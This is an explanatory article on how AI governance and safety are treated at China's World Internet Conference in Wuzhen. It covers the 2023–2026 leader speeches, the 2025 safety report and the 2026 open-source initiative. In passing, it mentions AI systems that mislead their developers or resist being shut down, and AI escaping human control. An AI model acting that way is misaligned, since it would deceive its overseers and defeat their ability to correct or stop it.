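# AI governance and safety at China's World Internet Conference in Wuzhen

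## What the conference is and how AI became its main subject

The World Internet Conference (WIC) is a meeting about the internet and its governance, held every year since November 2014 in Wuzhen, a canal town in Zhejiang province, eastern China. Since July 2022, WIC has also been the name of an international organisation based in Beijing, whose main annual event is the Wuzhen Summit. Chinese officials, technology executives, visiting ministers, UN officials and researchers give speeches there, and the organisers issue declarations and reports. For most of the first decade, participants talked about broadband, e-commerce, hacking and who should write the internet's rules. At the latest summit, from 2 to 5 November 2026, they talked mostly about artificial intelligence (AI).

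### Who runs it

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, hosted the early meetings with the Zhejiang provincial government. APNIC's *Event Wrap* (2015), written by visiting staff from the Asia-Pacific's internet address registry, names the same two hosts for the second meeting. Three UN bodies and the World Economic Forum joined as co-organisers that year, according to the state-run newspaper China Daily (2015).

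In July 2022 the conference became a membership organisation. The World Internet Conference's *About Us* (2024) page names six founders: the GSMA, the trade association of the world's mobile network operators; CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team; CNNIC, which administers the .cn domain; the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent; and Zhejiang Lab, a research institute backed by the provincial government. Only the GSMA is foreign. The highest authority is formally a General Assembly of the members, but it meets once every five years. In between, a Council governs and a Secretariat does the daily work. The organisation has 190 members from around 40 countries, made up of companies, institutions and individuals.

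From the first week, people disputed whether the change made the conference any more independent of the Chinese government. David Bandurski, the director of a research group that follows Chinese media, argued in China Media Project's *Taking China's Global Cyber Body to Task* (2022) that it did not. He expected the CAC to run the secretariat from inside its own offices, which would make the new body "a limb of the Party's formal external propaganda apparatus". He thought foreign executives and experts would join for market access, and the Party would use them as token supporters. He proposed a "WIC Hall of Shame" for those who signed up.

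The World Internet Conference describes itself quite differently: "The platform, starting in China, belongs to the internet community of the world." Huang Kunming, then head of the Communist Party's publicity department, said at the founding ceremony that the organisation answered a wide international call for dialogue and cooperation, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Inaugural Ceremony Held in Beijing* (2022).

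The formal host of the 2022 summit was the WIC itself and no longer the CAC, with the provincial government as organiser and UN agencies among the supporters, according to China Daily (2022). But the WIC's chair at that summit, Zhuang Rongwen, was also the minister in charge of the CAC, as China Daily's *2022 Wuzhen Summit* (2023) noted. This doesn't prove Bandurski's prediction about the secretariat, but it does mean that the regulator kept the top position. The WIC's long list of foreign members is weak evidence of independence by comparison.

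### What happens at a summit

Guests attend mostly by invitation. Hong Kong Free Press' *Not shared by all* (2015) lists the prime ministers of Russia, Pakistan and three Central Asian states and the heads of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among that year's guests. Apple, Microsoft and IBM sent representatives that year, and Apple's Tim Cook and Google's Sundar Pichai came in 2017. Rights groups and other campaigners are largely absent. Konstantinos Komaitis wrote in a 2022 Brookings commentary, *Protecting the open internet from China's latest governance body*, that civil society is "neither invited nor welcome". In 2026 the organisers opened some activities to public booking for the first time, according to Liu's *从两个视角，盘点2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会* (2026), a round-up from the Shanghai news site The Paper.

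The programme has four main parts, and statements carry different weight depending on where they are made. The opening ceremony features states and a few favoured companies. In 2026 the speakers included Premier Li Qiang, Spain's second deputy prime minister Yolanda Díaz and UN under-secretary-general Li Junhua, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026). The main forum is a plenary session of keynote speeches. A sub-forum is a smaller session where executives, academics and officials discuss a single subject, such as medicine, education or robots. A company founder's opinion on such a panel does not commit anyone else, especially not the Chinese government.

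The fourth part, the Light of Internet Expo, is a trade fair. In 2025, 670 companies from 54 countries and regions took part, according to China Daily's *Wuzhen Summit draws global spotlight on AI, digital cooperation* (2025), and more than 40 large AI models debuted there. Besides these four parts, the conference has an awards ceremony, a start-up competition and, in 2026, a meeting of ministers and a dialogue on AI among model developers.

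### The vocabulary of 2015

Much of the language that Chinese officials now apply to AI at Wuzhen dates from a speech about the internet. President Xi Jinping gave the speech, *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (Xi, 2015), when he opened the second conference in person on 16 December 2015. In it, he set out four principles and five proposals for governing the internet internationally.

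The first principle was respect for cyber sovereignty, by which Xi extended the UN Charter's sovereign equality of states to cyberspace. He said each country has the right to "independently choose their own path of cyber development", to decide how it regulates the internet and what public policies it adopts for it, and to take part in international governance on an equal footing. No country should therefore seek "cyber hegemony", interfere in another's internal affairs or support online activity that undermines another's national security. The principle implies that outsiders have no standing to object to domestic censorship, and it is also a complaint about American dominance of the network. The World Internet Conference's *Network Sovereignty* (2019), a longer treatment published on the conference's website, added a right to take "legitimate and reasonable measures" against aggression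 from outside.

The rival idea is multistakeholder governance, in which engineers, companies and civic groups take part alongside governments and no state has final authority. The bodies that manage domain names and technical standards work roughly this way. Xi called for "a multilateral approach with multi-party participation", which gives companies, technical communities and citizens a role, but within a system that states negotiate. Bandurski argues that cyber sovereignty transfers rights from individual internet users to the state.

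The second phrase to know is the "community with a shared future in cyberspace". Xi introduced it as the goal of his five proposals: build infrastructure, create an online platform for cultural exchange, develop the digital economy, maintain cyber security, and set up a fairer system of governance. It is the internet version of a broader foreign-policy slogan, the community with a shared future for mankind, and China Daily's *Jointly Build a Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace* (2019) called it a permanent theme of the conference. The community's members are sovereign states that give up nothing to a common authority, and sovereignty is the first of its principles. The phrase is also vague enough to apply to new subjects. In July 2026 the Foreign Ministry still used it to frame a paper on governing cyberspace in the age of "digital intelligence", which it submitted to a UN body,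 as USITO's *MOFA Released China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* reported.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which causes trouble for translators in nearly every text from Wuzhen, can mean both "safety" and "security", and English translators have to pick one. In English-language debates about AI, "safety" has come to refer mostly to systems that do harm through error or by escaping human control, and "security" to attackers, theft and threats to the state. The official English version of Xi's speech usually uses "security", as when he likened security and development to the two wheels of a cart. Near the end, though, it translates *anquan* as "safer" in a line about making the internet a better and cleaner home.

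The same ambiguity applies to AI. Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026) gives one of the four headings of that year's main document as "safeguarding security and trustworthiness". The Chinese word is *anquan*, which could equally have been translated as "safety". Liu's round-up uses the same word in a foreign guest's remarks on shared tests for AI systems, where an English speaker would almost certainly have said "safety". So an official who promises AI "security" in translation may be thinking of hackers, unreliable models, political stability or all three, and readers can tell which only from the surrounding sentences.

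### How AI moved to the centre

The themes of the summits show the shift fairly well, so long as one ignores their second halves, which in each of these years repeat the shared-future formula. The years that matter for AI are these:

- 2017, "Developing Digital Economy for Openness and Shared Benefits". AI was one technology among several; the chairman of the chipmaker Qualcomm's Chinese arm gave a speech on AI and 5G mobile networks.
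- 2018, "Creating a Digital World for Mutual Trust and Collective Governance". Xinhua, the state news agency, presented a computer-generated newsreader, which it billed as the world's first AI anchor.
- 2023, "Creating an Inclusive and Resilient Digital World Beneficial to All". The regulation of AI became a central subject, weeks after the Chinese government had announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles.
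- 2024, "Embracing a People-centered and AI-for-good Digital Future". AI entered the theme itself, and the WIC set up a specialised committee on it.
- 2025, "Jointly Building an Open, Cooperative, Secure, and Inclusive Digital and Intelligent Future". AI was one of the five areas into which the organisers sorted the sub-forums, and the expo's main focus.
- 2026, "Open Source and Openness, Joint Contribution and Shared Benefits". The theme took up open-source models, meaning AI models whose weights (the learned numbers that make them work) anyone may download and run.

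In 2017 and 2018 AI was mainly something for companies to show at the conference, and its governance became a subject as well from 2023. The timing suggests that the conference followed Beijing's policy on AI governance more than it shaped it. The 2026 theme goes further by taking a position on how freely developers should release powerful models, which governments elsewhere still debate.

The 2025 summit had 24 sub-forums and over 1,600 participants from more than 130 countries and regions, according to China Daily. The 2026 summit had 27 sub-forums, the most so far, and about 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions. Ten of the 27 had AI or a Chinese word for "intelligence" in their names, and six dealt directly with governance, by Liu's count. The two groups seem to overlap, because one of the governance sessions was a forum on AI innovation and governance. Counting names also understates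 AI's share, since the subject came up a good deal in other forums. Without a matching count for 2025, it is hard to say how fast that share is growing.

The conference is about as big as it was a decade ago. APNIC put attendance in 2015 at around 2,000 people from 120 countries, which is more people than attended in 2026. The 2022 summit had over 2,100, including online participants. Guests now come from more places and spend more of their time on AI.

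The Chinese government's main AI event is the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai every July, rather than the Wuzhen conference. Xi gave the keynote in Shanghai in 2026, and an agreement to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization was signed at the same event, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 was also released in Shanghai, and the WIC only relayed it, on a page hosted by China Daily (2025).

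### Who wrote the record

Most public information about these meetings comes from the organisers or Chinese state media. These sources are good enough for dates, themes, names and official wording, and the outlets agree closely because they work from the same announcements. They are much weaker at reporting disagreement. Tao and Yin (2026), in *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*, wrote for the Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, that several foreign participants were impressed by China's advances in AI. That may be true, but the story would have been unlikely to include a guest who thought otherwise.

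In some years, foreign reporters have been able to get in and provide a check on official accounts. In 2015 the organisers shut out the New York Times for the second year running, one of its reporters said. Shortly before, Lu Wei, then head of the CAC, had told a press conference that China "only welcomes friends" and denied that the country practised censorship, Hong Kong Free Press reported. Other foreign media covered that summit, and their reports include details that official ones tend to lack. Reuters noted that Facebook and Twitter, both blocked in China, worked normally for delegates in Wuzhen, and quoted the security entrepreneur Eugene Kaspersky telling a forum that Wuzhen had the best internet connection in the country.

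Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, and GreatFire.org, which monitors Chinese censorship, both called for a boycott of the same summit. A Reporters Without Borders representative quoted by Global Voices (2015) said that the first conference's real aim had been to make internet companies that wanted to operate in China "fall into line".

Amnesty International's *Tech companies must reject China's repressive internet rules* (2015) urged companies to reject Chinese censorship and any notion of internet sovereignty that attacked free expression or privacy. It did not ask them to stay away from the conference, although many accounts, including Brookings' commentary, list Amnesty among the boycotters. Amnesty also noted that police had detained seven people who demonstrated outside the first conference for access to banned websites. Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, LinkedIn and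 Netflix still went to Wuzhen that December.

The record is also more complete for some parts of the programme than for others. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published the full text of Xi's 2015 speech in English and an official report of his 2023 video address, *Xi Jinping Delivers a Video Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2023). Speakers at sub-forums rarely get more than two sentences in a newspaper, chosen by a reporter.

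## What Chinese leaders have said about AI at Wuzhen

A speech by a senior leader is better evidence of state policy than anything else on the Wuzhen programme, because the speaker helps make the policy and ministries repeat the wording. Xi Jinping addressed the 2023 summit by video. In 2024 he sent a shorter video message, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang gave the keynote in person. Li Shulei, the head of the Communist Party's publicity department, gave the keynote in 2025, and Premier Li Qiang, the head of government, gave it in 2026. China's foreign ministry and state media summarised the speeches from 2023 to 2025, while Xinhua published Li Qiang's in full. This is partly why the 2026 speech seems to contain more about AI.

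### From 2023 to 2025

In 2023 Xi mentioned AI in only one sentence, saying that China was ready to work with all parties to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative and promote "the safe development of AI", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This ended a passage on security, just after he mentioned the "conflicts in rules, social risks and ethical challenges" that technology brings, but he did not say which risks he had in mind. He was clearer about who should set the rules, saying that states should respect each other's cyber sovereignty and ways of governing the internet, and that nobody should seek hegemony or form opposing blocs in cyberspace.

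*习近平向2023年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会开幕式发表视频致辞* (2023), a Chinese report of the speech, uses the word *anquan* to describe both the AI development Xi wanted and the "peaceful and secure" cyberspace he had called for a few lines earlier.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) lists eleven proposals, which include nearly every position that leaders later repeated at Wuzhen. The government asks developers to make their systems more explainable and predictable, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also wants AI systems to be tested according to how risky they are. It asks states, especially major powers, to be prudent with military AI, and to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised crime.

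The government supports talks "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI, and wants developing countries to have a bigger say. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that obstruct other countries' AI. The target is presumably American controls on chip exports, although the document names no country. Its suggestions are not binding on anyone, including China.

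Xi gave AI more prominence a year later, in his message to the 2024 summit. He said that AI and other new technologies had greatly increased people's ability to understand and reshape the world, and had also brought "a series of unpredictable risks and challenges", according to *Xi Jinping Sends Congratulations to the Opening Ceremony* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This wording is very close to the initiative's, and again he didn't name a particular risk. He called innovation "the primary driver", security "the baseline requirement" and inclusiveness the core value. The order of that list doesn't by itself make security less important, because a baseline requirement is a condition that innovation has to meet.

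The ministry's report of that message contains nothing on who should govern AI, but Ding covered governance in the keynote. Dong and Wang (2024), reporting for Xinhua, list his four proposals: fairer global governance that respects each state's cyber sovereignty, cooperation on research in AI and other fields, help for developing countries, and stronger network security under the law. He began with two problems, a widening digital divide and worsening cyber security. Xinhua's English report, *Chinese vice premier calls for global joint efforts to build digital future* (2024), also opens with them.

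Li Shulei's 2025 keynote seems to contain the least about AI of all the speeches. Fan (2025), in *Summit urges joint efforts in shared digital future*, reports that he called for digital infrastructure, better digital literacy, a narrower "digital and intelligence divide" and more cultural exchange. Fan's account of the speech doesn't mention AI risk. Wang (2025), in *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens in east China*, lists respect for cyber sovereignty and a balance of "development and safety" among four agreed principles, but attributes them to "attendees", not to Li.

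Beijing was probably still interested in the dangers of AI that year. Six days earlier, in *共同开创可持续的美好明天*, a speech to the APEC summit in South Korea, Xi (2025) had called for AI to develop in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. He had also promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, through which countries would cooperate on development strategies, rules and technical standards. Li's job is propaganda and culture, and a few paragraphs in China Daily don't reliably show what he left out. The following year, for example, Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for people-centered internet development amid AI advances* (2026) omitted the four problems that take up the middle of Premier Li Qiang's speech, although Xinhua's Chinese report of the same day included them.

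### Li Qiang's speech of November 2026

Li Qiang talked about AI at length on 3 November 2026, but presented it as the latest stage of the internet. Xi had already addressed AI governance as a subject in its own right at the Shanghai conference in July, in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). This may be why Li mentioned neither the 2023 initiative nor the new cooperation organisation.

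Li (2026) began *Keynote Speech by H.E. Li Qiang Premier of the State Council* with what the official translation calls the internet's "intelligent transformation". He said the internet has changed in three ways. It has gone from infrastructure to a way of life, with connected cars, service robots and smart glasses as its new endpoints. It has also gone from a technical tool to a driver of change in whole industries, as computing, electricity, data and networks merge. Finally, it has gone from only carrying information to being "a force for intelligent generation". With large models and agents connected to it, he said, the internet is beginning to acquire capabilities for "self-learning, decision-making, execution and autonomous evolution".

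Li meant this as good news, and then predicted wider thinking and progress for civilisation. People who worry about losing control of AI would see the same four capabilities as central to the problem. Li did not connect these capabilities with the warnings he gave later in the speech.

Li opened the second part with a choice between "technological supremacy" and "a people-centered approach", though hardly anyone at Wuzhen would argue for the first. He used the contrast to say that technology should be judged by whether it adds to people's abilities and choices without making them subordinate or widening the gaps between them. He attributed the fear that innovation might "spin out of control" to "many" people, not to the government. He then raised four problems.

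Li began by saying that machines are taking over activities that once only humans could perform, and that many people fear machines will end up controlling them. He listed "how to ensure that technology remains under human control" among the urgent new challenges. The phrase in Xinhua's full Chinese text includes the word for "always" (始终), which the English version omits. Li's answer was that "human agency must remain paramount", however human-like AI becomes, and that machines must stay trustworthy tools. He didn't explain how to achieve this or how people might lose control, and he didn't mention testing, ways to shut a system down or limits on what developers may build.

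He was much more specific about the ethics of algorithms. He said that algorithms that put efficiency above everything can trap ordinary workers "in the system", and that sellers use big data to charge some customers more than others. He also said that biased algorithms can deepen social divisions, and that "information cocoons", in which people see only more of what they already like, can harden their views. These are mostly complaints about delivery, shopping and news apps that people use every day, and the software behind them can be far simpler than the agents he had described at the start.

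His third problem was *anquan* as digital and physical systems merge. He listed cyberattacks, data theft, model hallucinations (confident falsehoods), data poisoning (planting bad material in the data a model learns from), deepfakes and disinformation. Because smart grids, homes and factories are now everywhere, he said, failures spread further and their real-world effects are harder to predict. He asked for more controllable innovation, tighter precautions and fuller cooperation. The official English heading uses "security risks", but English speakers would call part of this list safety, since hallucinations are faults in the model that can occur without an attacker.

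The last problem was the digital and AI divide. More than two billion people are still offline, and countries differ widely in their large models, good data, computing power and fast networks. Li said that AI improves so quickly that those ahead tend to pull further ahead, and that without effective action the imbalance between rich and poor countries could become lasting. He wanted new technologies to become public goods that benefit the whole world.

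The speech omits several dangers that get a lot of attention elsewhere. Li did not mention AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons, models that deceive their developers, AGI, or states' use of AI for surveillance and censorship. He also left out military AI and terrorist misuse, although the government had included both in the 2023 initiative. He came close to mentioning mass unemployment when he said that AI should not replace people wholesale and should help them find better work.

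Li's proposals in the third part were broader than the problems. He said countries should encourage open source and do research jointly, and that China would promote technology transfer and share knowledge. He also said countries should keep technology trustworthy and controllable, and that the faster innovation goes, the more tightly people must hold the reins of *anquan*, to prevent loss of control and misuse. He called for more attention to the Global South, where China would support digital infrastructure, training and technical skills. Countries should work out the rules through "true multilateralism", he said, accept that some disagreement is normal, and look for common ground. Li gave no dates or budgets and named no body to do the work.

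### Which positions recur

Five positions come up often enough in leaders' speeches and the initiative to count as settled policy, but support for them at Wuzhen itself is uneven.

- Development and *anquan* belong together. The government asked for "equal emphasis" on them in 2023, Xi gave his version in 2024, and Li said in 2026 that countries should coordinate the two better. None of them said which should win when they conflict.
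- AI should be a shared public good. In 2023 Xi talked at Wuzhen about sharing the fruits of the internet, and Ding did the same in 2024. Xi spoke of public goods in AI at APEC in 2025, and Li made a similar point at Wuzhen a year later.
- Richer countries should help the Global South. This is the steadiest of the five, though its content has changed. Leaders used to talk mainly about getting people online and teaching them digital skills, and Li added the gaps in models, data and computing power.
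- The United Nations should have a central role. At Wuzhen this is the weakest. The clearest statement is in the initiative, and Li did not name the UN at all in 2026. China has meanwhile put its effort into the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Francis Gurry, a vice chair of the WIC, praised at the 2025 summit, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit eyes open, inclusive digital future* (2025). Li's silence shouldn't bear too much weight, since the Foreign Ministry had sent a UN body its position paper on cyberspace only that July.
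- States should not put up barriers to technology. In 2023 Xi objected to hegemony and rival blocs in cyberspace. Li's objection in 2026 was to governments that stretch the idea of national security too far, and to a "digital iron curtain".

Xi used the term "cyber sovereignty" in 2023 and Ding used it in 2024, but Li did not in 2026. He said instead that countries have different ideas and paths for governing cyberspace, which keeps much of the meaning. This is probably a change of tone, and a sensible one for a host who wants foreign guests to talk about openness.

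### How open is China's own technology?

Li used the phrase "digital iron curtain" in his proposal on security, right after he objected to overstretching national security. The original iron curtain was the closed border between the Soviet bloc and the West. Li seems to have meant foreign restrictions on Chinese technology companies and on China's access to advanced chips, though he accused no country by name.

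China blocks many foreign websites, including Facebook. This makes the iron curtain metaphor awkward, since the governments behind the first iron curtain also kept out foreign newspapers and jammed foreign radio. Chinese officials see no contradiction, because in their view cyber sovereignty covers the filtering. The filtering also doesn't break any specific promise in Li's speech, since he promised openness in innovation, technology transfer and knowledge but didn't mention foreign websites.

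China's draft export controls are a harder test of Li's offer, because they would apply to what he offered to share. On 16 October 2026, eighteen days before he spoke, the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

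According to AsiaOne, the commerce ministry said in its defence that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

This answers much of the objection. Nobody would have to withdraw a model whose weights are already online, and foreigners could go on using Chinese chatbots. But the exemption protects past releases better than future ones. If developers need a licence, even a simple one, before publishing a new model in a listed category, officials will decide case by case how open Chinese AI will be. A government that restricts exports to prevent misuse is also making a security argument. Whether that argument is overstretched, in Li's sense, depends on how broad the final list is and how freely the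 ministry grants licences.

On the day of Li's speech, a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, about the risks of the AI era. She repeated his lines almost word for word, including "digital iron curtains", as Tao and Yin reported. Such repetition is good evidence that the lines are approved policy and that other officials will keep using them, but much weaker evidence of what the state will do. Li did not mention the draft controls, and nobody could tell from his speech which technologies the commerce ministry will restrict.

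## What the declarations and reports say and how they were made

Some documents issued at Wuzhen discuss AI risk in far more detail than any leader's speech there, but they carry much less authority. None binds a state or a company, and the wording of most needed only the organisers' approval.

### Who has to agree

Guests at the first conference, in November 2014, found a draft joint statement slipped under their hotel doors overnight. It isn't clear who delivered it. The statement's main point was that each nation has the right to develop, use and govern the internet, which is the idea behind cyber sovereignty. Some guests objected, and the organisers did not mention the statement on the final day.

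The objections worked because a joint statement needs the guests' support. In 2015 the organising committee issued the Wuzhen Initiative in its own name, so no guest could block it. The initiative's five appeals to all countries closely follow the five proposals in Xi's speech two days earlier.

Fadi Chehadé, then president of ICANN, which coordinates domain names, called the initiative a good step, but this did not make ICANN a party to the text. The same month, he announced that he would co-chair a new advisory committee to the conference after leaving ICANN.

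The parties to a negotiated text bargain over the wording, and then each one signs or refuses. In July 2026, for example, 29 states from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe signed the agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, Xinhua reported. The list of signatories shows who supports it and who stayed out. A text written by the organisers is good evidence of what they want and, given the CAC's role at Wuzhen, of what Chinese regulators are comfortable with, but it is hardly any evidence of what the guests think.

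### The first papers on AI and the committee behind them

In 2023 the WIC released its first big document on the current wave of AI, a research report on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) with a "consensus" attached. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, the WIC's main safety report of 2025, summarise the 2023 document's position as "actively promoting and steadily advancing" the technology. This is the usual Chinese pairing of development with caution. The 2023 document was the WIC's own and did not commit any government, despite the word "consensus".

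The *Research Report on Global AI Governance* appeared on a WIC page hosted by China Daily on the last day of the 2024 summit. It describes two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI and the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement that provides for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. So the WIC was already presenting the UN as the place for AI governance a year before its 2025 report. Another paper, published in April 2025, covers AI for sustainable development and the gap between rich and poor countries.

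By then the WIC had a permanent body for this work, the Specialized Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which it set up at the 2024 summit. The committee has over 190 members from companies, research institutes, professional associations and international organisations, according to China Daily (2025). The WIC's own membership, counted separately, had grown to more than 240 by November 2026, according to *携手构建全球人工智能开源生态* (Qiushi, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Communist Party's main theoretical journal.

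Wang Jian, who chairs the committee, founded Alibaba Cloud and directs Zhejiang Lab, so he has ties to two of the WIC's six founding members. Of the committee's three programmes, Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the one on standards, Zeng Yi the one on safety and governance, and Sun Maosong of Tsinghua University the one on industry. China Daily (2025) reported that in November 2025 the members also approved new vice chairs from companies including 360 Group, which sells security software, and Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay. Firms that build and sell AI therefore help run a body that proposes rules for it, which is common in standards work but is a reason not to treat the committee as an independent watchdog.

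The standards programme prepared its own report for the 2025 summit, on problems such as developing countries' uneven participation in setting technical standards. The safety report is more ambitious.

### The 2025 report on safety and governance

Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh presented the report at Wuzhen on 8 November 2025. Zeng heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at Cambridge, directs a programme there on the future of AI. They were co-leads, but the writing group consisted of 14 people from Zeng's institutes, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the WIC's staff. Ó hÉigeartaigh is not listed as a member of that group, though the closing credits name him second, after Zeng.

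The much longer list of contributors includes staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, the model developer MiniMax and Shanghai AI Lab, and about a dozen people from outside China, among them the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the philosopher Vincent C. Müller. Some of those listed only sent comments. In its announcement, on a page hosted by China Daily (2025), the WIC says experts unanimously praised the report's "integrity and constructiveness", which does not mean they agreed with every recommendation. No government endorsed the text. The World Internet Conference (2025) offers it as "a reference" for governments, companies and researchers.

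Zeng and colleagues begin with risks from the technology itself. Models sometimes gain abilities suddenly as they grow, and developers still have a poor understanding of why models invent facts, show bias or fail to do what their trainers intend. Regulators can't keep up, because international negotiations take years and new models arrive every few months or weeks. The report then turns to risks from wide use and deliberate abuse: deepfake fraud, election interference, discrimination in hiring and lending, job losses, and concentrated market power.

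The most serious risks in the report are global and include threats to human survival. Zeng and colleagues expect these risks to grow as developers approach AGI and possibly superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their examples are failures of energy supply, transport and finance that cross borders, and autonomous weapons that escape control, lead commanders to misjudge an enemy and draw in nuclear forces. They also discuss AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The report's discussion of extreme risks goes well beyond Li Qiang's speech a year later.

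The report covers loss of control less fully than this suggests. Zeng and colleagues want countries to agree to address the risk of AI "running out of human control", and list some steps: principles for trustworthy AI, requirements for its use in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile work, better tracing of how it is ultimately used, and an agreement against misuse. Most of these steps restrict what people do with AI. They would do little about a system that misleads its developers or resists being shut down, and the report hardly discusses how control might be lost in that way.

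The recommendations are where the report is most detailed. An appendix sets out 25 mechanisms, each with a model from another field, such as aviation or public health. The main ones are:

- An international network would track the most advanced models and share information about their capabilities and about safety incidents. Countries would also test models jointly and publish the results.
- Countries would recognise each other's safety tests and build a shared set of testing tools, so that regulators with little expertise could use them.
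- States would agree rules for computing power, data and open-source algorithms, in order to reduce misuse at its source.
- In an emergency, governments would act together to suspend hazardous research, halt dangerous deployments, or restrict flows of money and technology.
- Reviewers would regularly assess in public whether states keep their commitments. Poor performance would count against a state's reputation, and disputes would go to binding mediation or arbitration.
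- Poorer countries would get technology, training and money, including from development funds and bonds. Creditors might write off some debt for countries that meet agreed targets.

A new platform under the United Nations would eventually coordinate much of this. It would have a mandate from the General Assembly and "necessary implementation and oversight authority", and international conventions would gradually add obligations for member states. Technical experts would handle routine risks, while serious ones would go to national representatives and, if necessary, to senior government leaders.

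The emergency powers are the most demanding part of this programme and have the largest gaps. Zeng and colleagues do not specify how dangerous a project must be before anyone may stop it, who would decide, or what would happen if the state concerned refused. The model they cite is the emergency committee of the World Health Organization, which advises the organisation's head and cannot give orders to countries. Zeng and colleagues also insist on respect for national sovereignty and for each country's "AI governance rights". A platform that could halt research inside China or the United States would require that state to give up some of its sovereignty, and the report does not resolve this conflict.

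The report's case for a UN body is stronger on participation. It cites UN figures showing that only seven of the 193 member states took part in all seven major AI governance initiatives of recent years, and that 118 took part in none. A UN body would include those 118, but it would be slower, which is a problem given the report's own account of how slowly states negotiate.

Parts of the report follow the official Chinese line closely. Zeng and colleagues criticise export controls, "technological blockades" and rules made by "small cliques", and they offer China's rules on labelling AI-generated content as an example for others. Yet some of their proposals look similar to the controls they criticise. They propose tracing the final use of a technology and stopping its spread to dangerous users, which are both standard parts of export control, but they want states to do this together under common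 rules rather than individually.

The report also draws on the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by scientists from many countries; the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk; and the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. This is fairly good evidence that Chinese researchers can discuss extreme AI risk under the WIC's name and that the organisers don't mind. It is weak evidence that the government agrees with the researchers, let alone that it would accept inspections.

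### The 2026 Action Initiative

*Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem*, the WIC's next major AI publication, came out in April 2026. Its summary is almost entirely about opportunities, such as one-person companies, Chinese developer communities that are global from the start, and a "flywheel effect" as more people build on shared models. Seven months later, open source was the theme of the whole summit.

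The WIC released the Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open Artificial Intelligence at the main forum on 4 November 2026. According to Qiushi, the release was part of the "Wuzhen Dialogue on AI", a discussion among heads of technology companies and developers of open-source models. Ren Xianliang, the WIC's secretary-general, presented the initiative to the press the next day. Neither Liu nor Science and Technology Daily names any government or company as a signatory, so it appears to be the organiser's own text, like the Wuzhen Initiative of 2015.

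The initiative has 18 proposals under four headings: openness and development, *anquan* and trustworthiness, dialogue and governance, and mutual benefit and inclusiveness. By Liu's account, the WIC addresses them to governments, international organisations, technology companies, technical communities and the public. It asks them all to give equal weight to development and *anquan*, and to treat openness as public infrastructure for AI and as the starting point for governing it. The initiative also deals with the growing importance of computing power, data and talent. *乌镇峰会发布开放AI行动倡议 推动算力数据共建共享* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, presents the initiative in its headline as a push to build and share computing power and data.

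The heading on *anquan* matters most for AI safety, but Liu and Science and Technology Daily give only the headings and the total, not the proposals underneath. Readers therefore can't tell whether the WIC asks developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before they release its weights, or only to protect it against attackers and fix its faults, which would be a very different commitment.

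Qiushi's commentator makes the political argument for the initiative, saying that open models give small companies in developing countries a cheaper way to use AI. These companies cannot afford to train a large model from scratch or pay the high fees for the leading closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer. The commentator accuses "individual countries" of trying to monopolise advanced chips, data and computing power, and "individual companies" of using broad regional restrictions in their user agreements to shut out competitors. The commentator concludes that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, since models learn from data that all of humanity produced.

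The point about cost is good, and foreign governments that want to depend less on American companies will probably find it attractive. It is also convenient for China, whose companies make the best open models. The commentary doesn't address misuse of open models, the main safety objection to releasing them.

### How the two texts differ, and whether anyone acted on them

In their report, Zeng and colleagues call safety "the foremost objective" of a governance system, while the initiative starts from openness. The difference may reflect the texts' origins rather than a change in the WIC's position within a year, since a safety programme wrote the report and the conference issued the initiative for a summit about open source. But the initiative had the platform of the main forum and the support of a Party journal, and officials are more likely to quote it.

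They also treat open models differently. Zeng and colleagues see them as both a way to spread AI's benefits and a source of risk. They write that open models such as DeepSeek's make powerful AI cheaper and easier to get, then go on to discuss abuse. They also list open-source algorithms among the "highly sensitive areas" that need international rules. The published summaries of the initiative treat openness as good in itself, with *anquan* as an accompanying condition. Wang Jian was more cautious in person. He warned at the summit that open source does not mean having no boundaries, as Economic Daily (2026) reported in *开放协作托举人工智能普惠发展*.

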